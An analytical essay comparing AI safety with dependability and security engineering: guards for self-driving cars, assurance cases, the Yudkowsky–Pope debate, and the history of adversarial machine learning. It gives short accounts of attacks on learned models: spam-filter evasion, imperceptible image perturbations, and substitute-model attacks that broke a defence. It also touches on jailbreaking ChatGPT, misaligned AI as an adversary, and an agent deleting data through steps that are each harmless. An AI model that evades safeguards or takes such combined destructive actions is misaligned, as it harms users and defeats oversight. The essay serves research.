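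The claim that learned systems decay in use has the closest precedent. In the 1970s Meir Lehman, who had studied the growth of large programs at IBM, proposed laws of software evolution. The first is that a program in real-world use must keep changing or become steadily less satisfactory. David Talby, quoted in an O'Reilly article on machine learning security, goes further and says that the accuracy of any model falls as soon as it enters production. That is too sweeping, because a model that reads printed digits from an unchanging form is unlikely to get worse.

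When the inputs do change, the effect can be large. Suppose a car's model misreads 1% of scenes on snowy roads and 20% on desert roads. It misreads about 2% overall in a country where 95% of the scenes are snowy, and about 19% where 95% are desert, with the same weights. The drug pump's failure rate depended on its operational profile in the same way. But while a government announces a new tax rate and a programmer knows which number to replace, nobody announces that the photographs reaching a model have slowly become unlike its training data.

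A company that sells a spreadsheet can promise that the sum function adds correctly without knowing how customers will use it. A company that sells a general-purpose language model cannot make so exact a promise about summarising or giving advice, because whether a model behaves correctly can depend on its use. In Wing's example, a model that looks for cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that inspects cars in a factory should not. Wing, writing in 2021, assumed that developers build each system for a particular task. General-purpose models have since made D and P harder to state, because somebody else may choose the task later. Researchers at UC Berkeley, commenting on a draft of NIST's guide, said that AI risks can require approaches of their own, partly because trained systems can have emergent properties, which are abilities their developers did not plan.

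Security tools can cause harm even when they work correctly. A network scanner lists the ways into a computer, which an administrator can use to close them and an intruder can use to get in. The scanner has not failed in the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, because it delivered the correct service to both. But AI companies train models to refuse certain requests, which makes refusal part of the service, so a model that helps the intruder has failed in the ordinary sense. The older vocabulary can therefore describe much of what people call misuse, provided that the company has said what the model should refuse. It is less useful for describing how much skill the model adds. A scanner is of little use to someone who cannot interpret its results, but a language model can explain them.

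The last claim is that a learned system may pursue its goal by means its designers did not foresee. Even an optimising compiler, which rewrites a program to make it faster, may delete a programmer's check for numeric overflow, because the rules of the C language let it assume that certain overflows never happen. The new program obeys the rules, but the programmer has lost a safety check without knowing it. Engineers wrote the compiler's transformations and can study them, but they have no such list of transformations for an agent that makes its own plans. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this problem to computer security, on the grounds that a system smarter than its designers may find ways to optimise that they did not think of.

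### Whether the security mindset suits AI alignment

The security expert Bruce Schneier uses the term "security mindset" for the habit of thinking about how things can be made to fail. Researchers disagree about whether it is a good guide to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for it in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017).

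Yudkowsky starts with a system that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. Random inputs will hit one of these about once in 10²³⁰⁰ tries, so even at a billion tries a second the system would run until the end of the universe without misbehaving. An attacker who understands the system may find one directly. Yudkowsky argues that the damage comes from optimisation, and that a human adversary is only one source of optimisation. Anything that searches hard for a particular outcome can push a system into states its designers never imagined.

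He then separates ordinary paranoia from a deeper skill. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines a thief stealing the password file, so they encrypt it and hide the key. A programmer with the deeper skill stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a login attempt against but cannot turn back into the password. The system then doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

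For AI, this means not relying on a guess about how much a system might improve overnight. Yudkowsky would have the system measure its own improvement and stop at a set limit until a programmer has checked it. He would also let it use only methods that an operator has approved, which is Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. In a second dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he argues that engineers cannot add this kind of robustness at the end, especially in a project so new that it has no practices to copy.

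Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, replies that machine learning is unlike security. Developers can swap neighbouring layers of a language model with little loss of performance, or add together the weight changes from separate training on two tasks and get a model that is good at both. Similar changes would ruin a cryptographic system. For example, a salt, a random value that protects stored passwords, becomes nearly useless if a programmer adds it after hashing instead of before.

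Pope's more important argument is that alignment training usually has no adversary. Attackers adapt to a defence that stops 99% of new attacks, so it soon stops almost none. But a training technique that produces an AI with acceptable values 99% of the time will work as well next time, because nothing in the training process is trying to defeat it. He adds that the security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children. One commenter on his post replied that it helps with some teaching, such as choosing examples that don't let pupils infer the wrong rule.

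Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic about AI than Pope, yet he thinks people in an older field have already learned the relevant lesson. Pope, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, thinks learned systems are too strange for lessons from other fields to apply.

Pope's examples of tolerance do not rebut the kilobyte argument, because nobody chose the changes in them to cause harm. An image classifier may cope well with random specks on a photograph and still misread a photograph that an attacker has altered almost invisibly. His 99% also applies to each system that developers train. If the chances were independent, 69 systems would have only an even chance of all turning out well. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm one bad system can do.

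The claim that training has no adversary is true, but it does not fully answer Yudkowsky's argument, which rests on optimisation. Training is also optimisation, because it searches for weights that earn a high score. If human raters tend to prefer confident answers, training will favour confidence even where the model is wrong. Pope's remedy for bad behaviour is not to reward it, which he concedes is hard because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward. He can still reply that training, unlike an attacker, does not change its methods to get around a safeguard.

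Pope and Yudkowsky agree about more than the titles suggest. Pope accepts that users attack released models and that a clever prompter could quickly get past ChatGPT's training. He also accepts that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary, and both want to avoid creating one. Yudkowsky thinks avoiding it is much harder than Pope does, so he would add limits that hold even if training has gone wrong.

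Neither Yudkowsky nor Pope has measurements that would settle how hard it is. Yudkowsky argues through invented conversations, and Pope relies partly on comparisons with children and quantum mechanics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, similarly complain that Yudkowsky's later book with Nate Soares offers parables and analogies in place of evidence. They have a stake in the dispute, since they are defending their own work against critics who say it will destroy the world.

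## The view that the component is new but the engineering of the system is not

Like Yudkowsky, specialists in safety-critical systems want limits that do not depend on training, but their reason is more ordinary. They avoid relying on any part they cannot explain. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, have worked out this third position in detail. They accept that nobody understands a large learned model well enough to vouch for it, but they think engineers already know how to build a safe system around one.

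### Four states and three strategies

In their report on the assurance of AI systems, revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby place a system in one of four states. It is OK while it works properly and moves into error when a fault becomes active. From error it may return to OK, or it may end in safe failure, where it stops delivering its service but hurts nobody, or in unsafe failure.

The drug pump entered an error state at 00:30, when it stored a negative volume, and failed unsafely at 01:30, when it kept running. A check that halted the pump at any negative volume would have produced a safe failure, and the patient would have gone without the drug until a nurse restarted the pump. Some systems, such as an airliner in flight, have no safe failure because they cannot stop.

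Engineers can therefore keep the system from leaving OK (fault avoidance, which covers both prevention and removal), bring it back from error, or steer it towards safe failure. For aircraft software, fault avoidance has worked very well. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no accident in a modern aircraft was caused by a failure to verify its software against the safety requirements, although engineers mostly verify it with code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. When things did go wrong, the fault was in the requirements. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for instance, nobody had properly dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could make the flight software push the nose down.

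That record depends on people being able to work out what the code does, which nobody can do for a large learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, add that testing can cover only a fraction of the situations in which such a model may be used, and that mathematical proofs work only for small networks. Better training makes errors rarer, but it can't be the main support for a claim that the system is safe.

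Some arithmetic shows how much the other two strategies then have to achieve. Suppose that a learned component makes λ dangerous errors per million kilometres, and that the rest of the system turns a fraction c of them into recoveries or safe failures. The rate of unsafe failures is

λ(1 − c).

Fault avoidance reduces λ, the number of errors the component makes per million kilometres. All the other methods raise c, the share of those errors that are caught before they cause an unsafe failure. If λ is 100 and a regulator allows one unsafe failure in 100 million kilometres, c has to be 99.99%. A single safeguard that good is hard to build, but two in a row would be enough if each caught 99% of the errors that reached it.

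Engineers use guards, which are separate and usually simpler components that check or limit what another component does. They arrange guards in layers, called defence in depth, and build the layers differently so that they tend to fail on different occasions. Even if each layer catches 99% of errors on its own, the second may not catch 99% of those that get past the first, because both may miss the same errors.

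### Software of uncertain pedigree

Engineers had to cope with parts they could not inspect long before machine learning. A power station may buy a temperature sensor whose maker keeps its program secret, and a medical device may run on a commercial operating system with millions of lines of code. The industry calls this off-the-shelf software or software of uncertain pedigree (SOUP). Bloomfield and Rushby cite it as the precedent for learned components.

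Engineers usually respond by depending less on such a part. The power station's engineers might add a few lines of their own code to reject any sensor reading outside 0 to 400 °C, and any rise faster than the coolant can heat up. They might also add a second sensor from another maker. They can do both without knowing anything about the first sensor's program.

The precedent is a good reason to distrust learned components, but its remedy does not always carry over to them. Engineers know from physics which temperatures are possible, and thousands of other customers may have used the same sensor for years. No such bounds exist for what a camera system may report about a street, since "the road is empty" is a plausible output even when a child is standing in it.

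Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019), in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance*, studied an experimental self-driving vehicle that contained a mix of off-the-shelf parts, including image recognition. They also ran conventional analysis tools on YOLO, a common open-source vision program. The tools found ordinary bugs in the code around the network: memory leaks, possible divisions by zero, and missing checks that could let the program load wrong but plausible weights. For the network itself, they wrote that a traditional project would use diversity and defence in depth to reduce the trust it needed, but they did not know whether this was practicable for machine learning.

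### A self-driving car and its guard

Bloomfield and Rushby's most detailed example is the self-driving car. Learned perception turns data from cameras and other sensors into a model of the car's surroundings, including where the lanes are, what else is on the road and how fast those other things are moving. A separate action system uses this model to decide what the car should do next.

Suppose the action system proposes moving into the left lane at 30 metres a second (108 km/h). A guard can first simulate the manoeuvre, calculating the distance to every vehicle in the left lane throughout, and veto the move if any distance becomes too small. Programmers can write this guard in conventional code and verify it very thoroughly, because it contains only geometry and the laws of motion. But the guard takes the positions of the other vehicles from the car's model. If perception has missed a motorcyclist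 in the left lane, its calculations will be correct for an empty lane, and it will approve the move.

One way out is a guard so simple that it needs no learned perception. Automatic emergency braking, which as of 2024 the United States was due to require on new cars and light trucks by September 2029, can use a radar that measures the distance to whatever is ahead. If v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate at which they slow the car, it needs a distance of

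vt + v²/(2a)

to stop. At 30 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, this comes to 6 + 60 = 66 metres. The guard therefore brakes hard when a stationary object ahead is 66 metres away, whatever the object may be.

Engineers can give strong assurance for such a guard, but only under narrow conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. An emergency brake designed for these collisions does not protect a motorcyclist in the next lane.

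The emergency brake also stops the car when it should not. In their example, the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency brake detects only an obstruction and stops the car, perhaps causing a rear-end collision. They would therefore add a middle layer with its own, simpler learned perception, which treats the object as a possible hazard and makes the car change lanes. This layer has to act early, because a gentle stop at 2.5 metres per second squared would take 180 metres.

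Since the middle layer is also learned, nobody can assure it to the standard of the emergency brake. It does not have to meet that standard, because its role in the safety argument is only to reduce the number of emergencies that reach the brake. Suppose the main system gets into 100 emergencies over some distance and the brake fails in one of every 100, which gives one expected accident. If the middle layer resolves 90 of the emergencies first, the brake handles only ten, and the expected number of accidents falls to 0.1.

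Adding more guards soon makes the system depend on perception again. A car could have one emergency system for highways and another for city streets, but running both at once might cause too many false alarms. The car then needs a selector to recognise which kind of road it is on and switch between the two systems, and this selector will probably use machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this task simple enough that people can adequately trust a learned component to do it.

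They also discuss a 2018 crash in Arizona in which an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's perception software detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but it kept switching her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each switch it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it predicted her path poorly. A guard that relied on the same predictions would have been little help. An independent emergency brake might have been more use, but Uber had disabled the one that came with the car.

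In the longer term, Bloomfield and Rushby want to make the car's model of its surroundings easier to check. Most perception systems work backwards from images to the objects that caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby instead recommend predictive processing, in which the system uses its current model to predict what the sensors will report next, and corrects the model using the difference between the prediction and the report. If the model includes a woman walking at 1.4 metres a second, she should be 14 centimetres further on a tenth of a second later. A small difference leads to a small correction, but if the difference is large, something unexpected has happened and a slower, more deliberate process takes over.

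### From dependability to trustworthiness

The missed motorcyclist shows why Bloomfield and Rushby describe a spectrum of approaches. At one end, which they call the dependability perspective, engineers assume that nobody can have strong confidence in a learned component, so they surround it with guards that they fully understand. At the other end, the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to justify confidence in the component itself by the way they develop, test, analyse or restrict it. A car whose guard uses learned perception is in between. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that both perspectives had merit and invited others to explore more of the spectrum.

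Bloomfield and Rushby were less accommodating a year later. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they called aligning opaque models an intractable problem and concluded that engineers should "stop trying to align AI models" and build systems that use AI safely. They argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but never certifies software separately.

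They also argue that further training cannot make a language model dependable, because its defects are so numerous and each is so rare. Suppose a model has a million defects, each of which appears once in a billion uses. Together they cause a failure about once in every thousand uses, and a developer who removes a thousand of them reduces that rate by only 0.1%. The weak point in this argument is that defects may be related, so one round of training could remove a whole family of them. But the developer would still need a way to find out how many were left. In the 2024 paper on what might go wrong, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that adjusting a model to limit its risks is like "the fox guarding the henhouse".

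How well the alternative works depends on how much of the system is AI. The 2025 paper describes a continuum:

| Role of the AI | Example | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception in a mostly conventional system | Self-driving car | Conventional guards, or different learned ones |
| Main function of a system built for one purpose | Logistics | Guards designed around the known hazards |
| Nearly everything, inside a thin wrapper | A language model adapted to one task | Probably more AI, though conventional software for some tasks |
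| General work at a computer | Programming, research, correspondence | Often unclear, because correctness is hard to specify |

The advice to stop aligning models has a problem in the lower half of the table. Bloomfield and Rushby want AI-based checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor", but demonstrating that requires establishing how a learned model behaves, which they say nobody can do with much confidence. They could answer that people can test a checker more thoroughly because it has a narrower job than the model it checks. That is plausible for a checker that looks for private addresses in an email, but much less so for one that judges whether medical advice is sound.

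### When no simple checker exists

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 3,599 takes a little work, but anyone can confirm 59 × 61 by multiplying. Similarly, conventional tools can prove that some AI-written programs are correct, and a failed proof can yield a counterexample to send back to the model. A summary of a 300-page contract is harder to check because the checker has to understand the contract, and engineers who had a simple, reliable program that could do this would have little need for the language model.

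A few checks don't require knowing the right answer. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a query with a different race or gender and comparing the decisions. For a model that assesses loan applications, this would expose one kind of unfairness, though a model that rejected every applicant would still pass.

Engineers of critical systems justify trust in a system with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe or secure enough for a stated use. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for AI in health care, distinguishes three arguments a developer can make in an assurance case: the model is incapable of causing a certain harm, outside controls prevent the harm, or people can trust the model not to cause it even though it could. Guards support the second argument. But engineers need to know what a guard should prevent before they can design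 it, and nobody has a full list of the harms a general-purpose model might cause. If the model is also too capable for the first argument, part of the case has to rest on how the model itself behaves.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps, from describing its environment to completing the assurance case. Two of these steps, specifying how the system works and verifying that it works that way, are difficult with learned components in general. With a general-purpose model, the first five steps, including hazard analysis, are difficult too, because the model's maker does not know where people will use it. The developers of each application have to carry out those steps, and they would need to know which general claims about the model they can rely on. The paper compares the general quality of software to that of the metal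 in an aircraft part. Aircraft builders need to know the strength of the metal they use, but that knowledge is not enough to certify the aeroplane.

In their longer report, Bloomfield and Rushby also accept that general-purpose models are hard to guard, and that it is infeasible to guard artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that would outperform people at many tasks. In October 2025 they considered AGI remote and thought any response to it would have to come from outside the system. By their own account, their method would do little to guard against AGI if it arrived sooner than they expect.

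The difficulty for their critics is that arguments from a model's behaviour are still weak. *Alignment Plausibility* itself calls trust the argument the field is "currently least equipped to make". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 AI companies on their plans for managing severe risks. The weakest part was assurance processes, the measures against losing control of a model, for which nine companies scored 10% or less. None gave evidence that its measures would meet the thresholds set for them. The scores cover only written plans, so some companies may have done more than their frameworks describe.

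Even when AI researchers write assurance cases, they sometimes leave out the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of a case that claims a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and supports this with evidence alone. If the evidence were that the model failed at 50 test attacks, the researchers would still have to argue that the tests were no harder than real attacks, and that an attacker could not get better performance out of the model than the testers did.

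Guards are therefore not enough for general-purpose models, and adding good behaviour by the model may not be enough either. In Bloomfield and Rushby's tradition, a system is not allowed to operate without a convincing assurance case. Taken strictly, their position implies that the model should not be used at all for some purposes.

### The conclusions of IFIP Working Group 10.4

IFIP WG 10.4, the working group that did much to shape the field's vocabulary in the 1980s, took up the question in Kaunas, Lithuania, in May 2026. According to the group's *The Past Shapes the Future* (2026), the meeting opened by honouring Avižienis, Laprie and other founders, but it concluded that language models and agents introduce ways of failing that are "outside the scope of traditional dependability frameworks". Their outputs vary randomly and are sensitive to changes in their input data, and it is hard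 to tell whether they behave as their designers intended.

Agents add two problems. Their performance can get worse as they repeat a cycle of steps, and a series of actions that are harmless on their own can together cause harm. For example, an agent might move a company's invoices to temporary storage to free up space, and later empty it as routine cleaning. A guard that checked each action separately would approve both. Fixed limits on what the agent may delete would help in this case.

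IFIP WG 10.4 still wants engineers to adapt, rather than abandon, the core principles of fault tolerance, redundancy, formal specification and assurance arguments. For aviation, cars and infrastructure, it recommends independent assessment, validation in stages, and stricter assurance where a failure would do more damage. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position, though the agreement is not entirely independent. Stroud's talk at the same meeting, *Assurance Cases* (2026), covered topics from nuclear systems to AI safety cases. In it, Stroud thanks both Bloomfield and Rushby, and Bloomfield is a past or present colleague of Stroud's at the safety consultancy Adelard.

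The group also wants engineers to treat understandability as a main design goal. It prefers systems that people can take apart and audit to single end-to-end models, even if the single models perform better in the short term. In the self-driving car, this favours separate components for perception, planning and checking. A single network that turned camera images directly into steering commands would give the lane-change guard no explicit model of the road to use.

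Many of IFIP WG 10.4's complaints have nothing to do with machine learning. The group concluded that engineers already largely know how to build more dependable systems, but that companies have too little incentive to apply that knowledge. One of its examples is the Horizon scandal, in which faulty software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people in the British Post Office. Another is a forensic program. Claims in court put its false-positive rate at one in a million, but a later analysis put it closer to one in eight.

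The case for guards is most developed for self-driving cars. The participants agreed that these vehicles had not yet demonstrated reliable autonomous operation, even under restricted conditions. The published conclusions include no figures for this judgement. For 2026 to 2030, the group sees opportunities to define numerical criteria for accepting learned components, keep better records of incidents and of how often remote staff have to intervene, and develop assurance cases for complete systems.

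## Whether the fields differ or only their research communities

An idea can look new only because the people who proposed it did not know that others had it first. If machine-learning researchers have not read the work of dependability and security engineers, part of the dispute would disappear once they did. One way to check is to ask, case by case, whether a newcomer could have found the right answer in the older papers.

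### When adversarial machine learning began

Research on attacks against learned models is a good test case because two groups of researchers took it up separately and disagree about when it began. The familiar account begins with a deep learning paper, first circulated in 2013 and presented in 2014, in which Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues reported that object-recognition networks misread images after changes too small for people to see. They had been trying to understand how such networks reach their decisions. A popular illustration shows a photograph that a network labels a school bus, with 94% confidence, next to an almost identical one that it labels an ostrich, with 97%.

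Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this starting date the "primary misconception" about the field. They put its beginning in 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers get past filters that learn from examples. Lowd and Meek studied the same problem in 2005. The filters they studied add up a weight for each word in a message. In an example from Biggio's 2025 keynote, also called *Wild Patterns*, a spammer misspells two words and adds the word "campus", which lowers the score from 6 (spam) to −1 (legitimate mail). In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was suitable at all where someone has a reason to deceive it, and sorted attacks by whether they occur during or after training. By 2007 the subject had a workshop at NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, so deep-learning researchers could have come across it at one of their own conferences.

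Even the 2004 date depends on which work counts, since Biggio and Roli mention earlier work by Matsumoto and colleagues, who fooled fingerprint readers with fake fingers made of plastic-like materials. Biggio has a personal interest in the question, because his group published an important attack in 2013, just before the date he disputes. But other people wrote the spam papers, and their work contains part of the later idea. They looked for the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, much as Szegedy and colleagues later looked for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image.

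Szegedy and colleagues still could not have gotten their result from the older papers. It is not very surprising that a spammer can beat a filter that only adds up word weights, and anyone can see a misspelled word. It was unclear whether more complicated models had the same weakness, and in early 2013 some specialists thought they did not. Šrndić and Laskov, who had built detectors for malicious PDF files, found that their most aggressive attack succeeded about half the time against a detector that added up weights but only 0.025% of the time against a nonlinear one. They concluded that the nonlinearity made it robust. Later that year Biggio's group found an attack that also defeats nonlinear models, and in 2014 Šrndić and Laskov used it against detectors of this kind. Deep networks are also nonlinear, so a deep-learning researcher who had read the latest work at the start of 2013 might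 well have been reassured.

Not knowing the earlier work probably did more harm after 2013. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues published a defence called distillation, a way of training networks that made the usual attacks fail. Researchers broke it twice within a year. Papernot and others attacked a substitute model and reused the resulting inputs against the defended network. Carlini and Wagner searched for inputs that the network misreads with high confidence, rather than for the smallest change that causes an error. In his timeline, Biggio credits both ideas to his group's 2013 paper. If he is right, testing the defence with already published attacks could have exposed its weakness before anyone relied on it.

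People publishing on computer security, and not only newcomers from deep learning, overlooked the earlier papers. Biggio and Roli cite eleven papers that imply the field began in 2014, and they class eight of them as computer security.

### Newcomers on both sides

The security engineer Ross Anderson's 2021 talk slides, *Security Engineering and Machine Learning*, start earlier, in the 1990s. At that time, antivirus programs searched files for known strings, so virus writers made each copy of a virus look different. In the early 2000s, spam filters began to learn from the mail people received, and spammers responded by poisoning the filters' training data. By the end of that decade, a typical bank's fraud detection system extracted about 50 signals from customers' transactions, and the bank's engineers tried every standard classifier on them.

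Some concerns that now seem specific to AI also came up in this period. Anderson warned in a 2008 textbook that an intrusion detector based on data mining could discriminate against people, and that the owner of a neural network could not explain its decisions in court. Pattabiraman and colleagues added these two concerns, fairness and transparency, to dependability in 2022.

Anderson argues that the research seems new because the success of neural networks brought in many people who did not know this history. His example is inputs that make a model do as much work as possible, such as a few Chinese characters in a Russian text, which can stall a translation system. He writes that engineers of other systems have known for decades that they must either design for the worst case or limit how much computation a request can use, but that "today's ML enthusiasts ignore it". Reading the older work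 would clearly have helped here, since a limit on computing time works for a neural network exactly as it does for any other program.

Anderson had no such remedy for misread images. He told his audience that making a network robust damages its performance, and suggested building in alarms to detect attacks instead. Biggio says in his keynote that his own field has made only small progress in more than 20 years. Deep-learning researchers who had read all of that field's papers would have known about the problem sooner, but would not have found a solution.

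Security researchers have also made beginners' mistakes when using machine learning. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) examined 30 papers that applied machine learning to security problems such as detecting malware, all from the four leading security conferences. Each paper contained at least three common machine learning pitfalls. The papers were chosen as representative examples, not at random, but all had passed review at the most selective conferences in the field.

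### What studies of authors and papers measure

Counts are better evidence of a divide between research communities than anecdotes about researchers not reading each other's work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They divided researchers into those who work on AI safety, which they associate with controlling advanced systems, and those who work on AI ethics, which they associate with fairness and present harms. They then linked coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of the links were between researchers in the same group.

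The two groups are separated, but less than that figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were connected by a chain of at most five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random. They also emphasise that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so a few well-connected authors would lie on a large share of the routes between almost any two groups in this network. And 51% of the authors had published work with keywords from both fields.

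*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examined papers on both sides of the same divide and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged from the other side. Papers that did mention the other field usually did so superficially. Outright attacks on the other field were more common in ethics papers that referred to AI safety (5.5%) than in safety papers that referred to ethics (0.9%). The 95.4% is hard to interpret without a comparable figure for other fields, because most papers in any field ignore most neighbouring fields.

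Both studies concern a different gap from the one between machine learning and dependable computing. None of Roytburg and Miller's 12 conferences specialises in dependability, and they point out that co-authorship does not show who has influenced whom. Measuring the gap between machine learning and dependable computing would require counting how often machine-learning papers on faults and attacks cite work from conferences such as DSN, and checking whether that work affected the experiments.

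### Words that changed meaning

Researchers who do read each other's papers can still misunderstand them, because they use the same words differently. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines the dependability of a learned model as its "ability to minimize test-time prediction error". In the 2004 taxonomy, dependability is a property of a whole system, and safety is one of its attributes. Mohseni and colleagues instead treat safety as a property of the system and dependability as something its individual components contribute.

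The same models can rank differently under the two definitions. Suppose engineers test two sign-reading models on 1,000 road signs. Model A misreads ten, five of which are stop signs. Model B misreads 20, all of them parking signs that don't affect how the car drives. Model A is more dependable by the 2021 definition because its prediction error is lower, but a car with model B is the better choice by the 2004 definition, which also includes the severity of failures.

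Mohseni and colleagues did not make this change out of ignorance. Most of them worked at the chip maker NVIDIA. They reviewed 300 papers to connect machine-learning research with established safety principles, and they discuss the main industrial safety standards. They needed a word for what a component contributes and picked one that was already in use.

By contrast, the meaning of "trustworthiness" has broadened. In the 2004 taxonomy it was roughly a synonym for dependability, but by 2021 it also covered fairness and ethical conduct in Wing's list. A buyer who still used the two words interchangeably would be asking for very different things depending on which word they chose.

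"Safety" has become the most confusing of the three terms. Mohseni and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use it loosely for a model's resistance to attackers, which the older fields call security. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), uses Bloomfield and Rushby's distinction that safety is about the harm a system may do to its environment, while security is about the harm the environment may do to the system. The British government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on national security and crime.

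Chinese engineers have a harder time distinguishing safety from security, because they usually translate both words as *anquan*. Zhao gives a hypothetical example of a self-driving car with a safety argument based on the claim that every hazard its engineers identified has a countermeasure. An attacker who gets past the signature check on software updates could change the car's perception settings and make that argument invalid. If the documents call everything an *anquan* problem, reviewers may check the list of hazards again and never ask who might attack the car. Zhao does not measure how often such mistakes happen, but the example shows how vocabulary could affect the evidence reviewers ask for. Zhao proposes using a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

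### The safety engineers' complaint

Some safety engineers think that AI companies and researchers have adopted their terms without their methods. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, call this "safety revisionism". Khlaaf, who worked with Bloomfield on the 2019 self-driving vehicle study, comes from the older tradition. She and Myers West argue that "safety", "safety case" and "red-teaming" have acquired new definitions that make claims about AI sound as if they met established standards. Their main concern is military use, where a false impression of safety can lead to deaths.

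Above all, they miss an agreed threshold for risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. With a number like this, others can show that a claim of safety is false. Starr also thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that the people who build AI systems are making both judgements.

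Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, makes a related complaint about the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), to which 96 experts contributed. He writes that AI researchers mistake safety for the reliability of a model. Researchers in system safety, the tradition he works in, hold that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because the parts, the operators and the organisation interact badly. The report does recommend this approach and calls safety and reliability engineering "particularly relevant", but Dobbe points out that its executive summary omits the recommendation.

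Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied AI researchers' vocabulary to real accidents. They matched cases to three of the five technical problems into which an influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues divides the causes of AI accidents. One case was the Uber crash in Arizona, which an AI safety researcher might describe as absent supervision, since the safety driver was looking at her phone. But Uber managers could already supervise drivers by reviewing their behaviour in the car and rarely did so, and the accident investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could override the automation, which AI researchers call safe interruptibility, but he relied on the automation too much to be ready to act.

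These cases show that a list of technical problems leaves out much of what causes accidents. They are less useful for judging AI safety research as a whole, because there are only a handful of them and Raji and Dobbe chose them to fit their argument. Safety engineers also already had methods for products like cars. Raji and Dobbe accuse AI researchers of neglecting engineering practice, which is a milder charge than co-option.

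As for the co-option charge, it is easy to show that the words have changed meaning, and the assurance cases without arguments described in the previous section suggest that some of the method has been lost too. It is much harder to show that anyone changed the words to lower the standard. Mohseni and colleagues redefined dependability openly, in a paper that urges machine-learning researchers to learn from safety engineering. Whatever the motive, the practical danger is that a hospital that reads "safety case" on a supplier's document may assume that it contains what a safety case in the nuclear industry would contain.

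### Known uses and known hazards

The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes AI safety as an "organic evolution" of traditional research on safe technology, because AI safety researchers also build practical remedies, test systems in simulation and analyse their inner workings. But these are similarities of method, and two fields can arrive at similar methods independently, as Szegedy and the spam researchers did.

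Defenders of a separate field have a better argument: the older methods start from a known use, and a general-purpose model has no single use. Bloomfield and Rushby concede part of this. By Dobbe's own summary, the *International AI Safety Report* says that reducing risks is harder for general-purpose AI because the range of possible uses is unusually broad, developers do not understand how the models work, and the systems act with more autonomy. Mohseni and colleagues add that most safety standards do not account for the statistical nature of learned models. They cite a review of car software by Salay and colleagues, who found that about 40% of the software safety methods do not apply to machine learning. That leaves about 60% that do, so the finding supports adapting the standards rather than ignoring them.

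*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that many projects that aim to reduce the harm from AI use nothing recognisable as engineering. If AI safety were only a branch of safety engineering, those projects would fall outside it. Dobbe would probably agree that engineering alone is too narrow, since his own tradition includes management, law and politics.

The critics accept that the uses of a general-purpose model are unknown, but they disagree with the defenders about what should follow. Khlaaf and Myers West list the failure to specify an intended application among the main obstacles to assessing AI. Dobbe argues that nobody can call a system safe without being able to say what it is for, so "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. The defenders conclude that the field needs new methods, because companies are releasing these models anyway.

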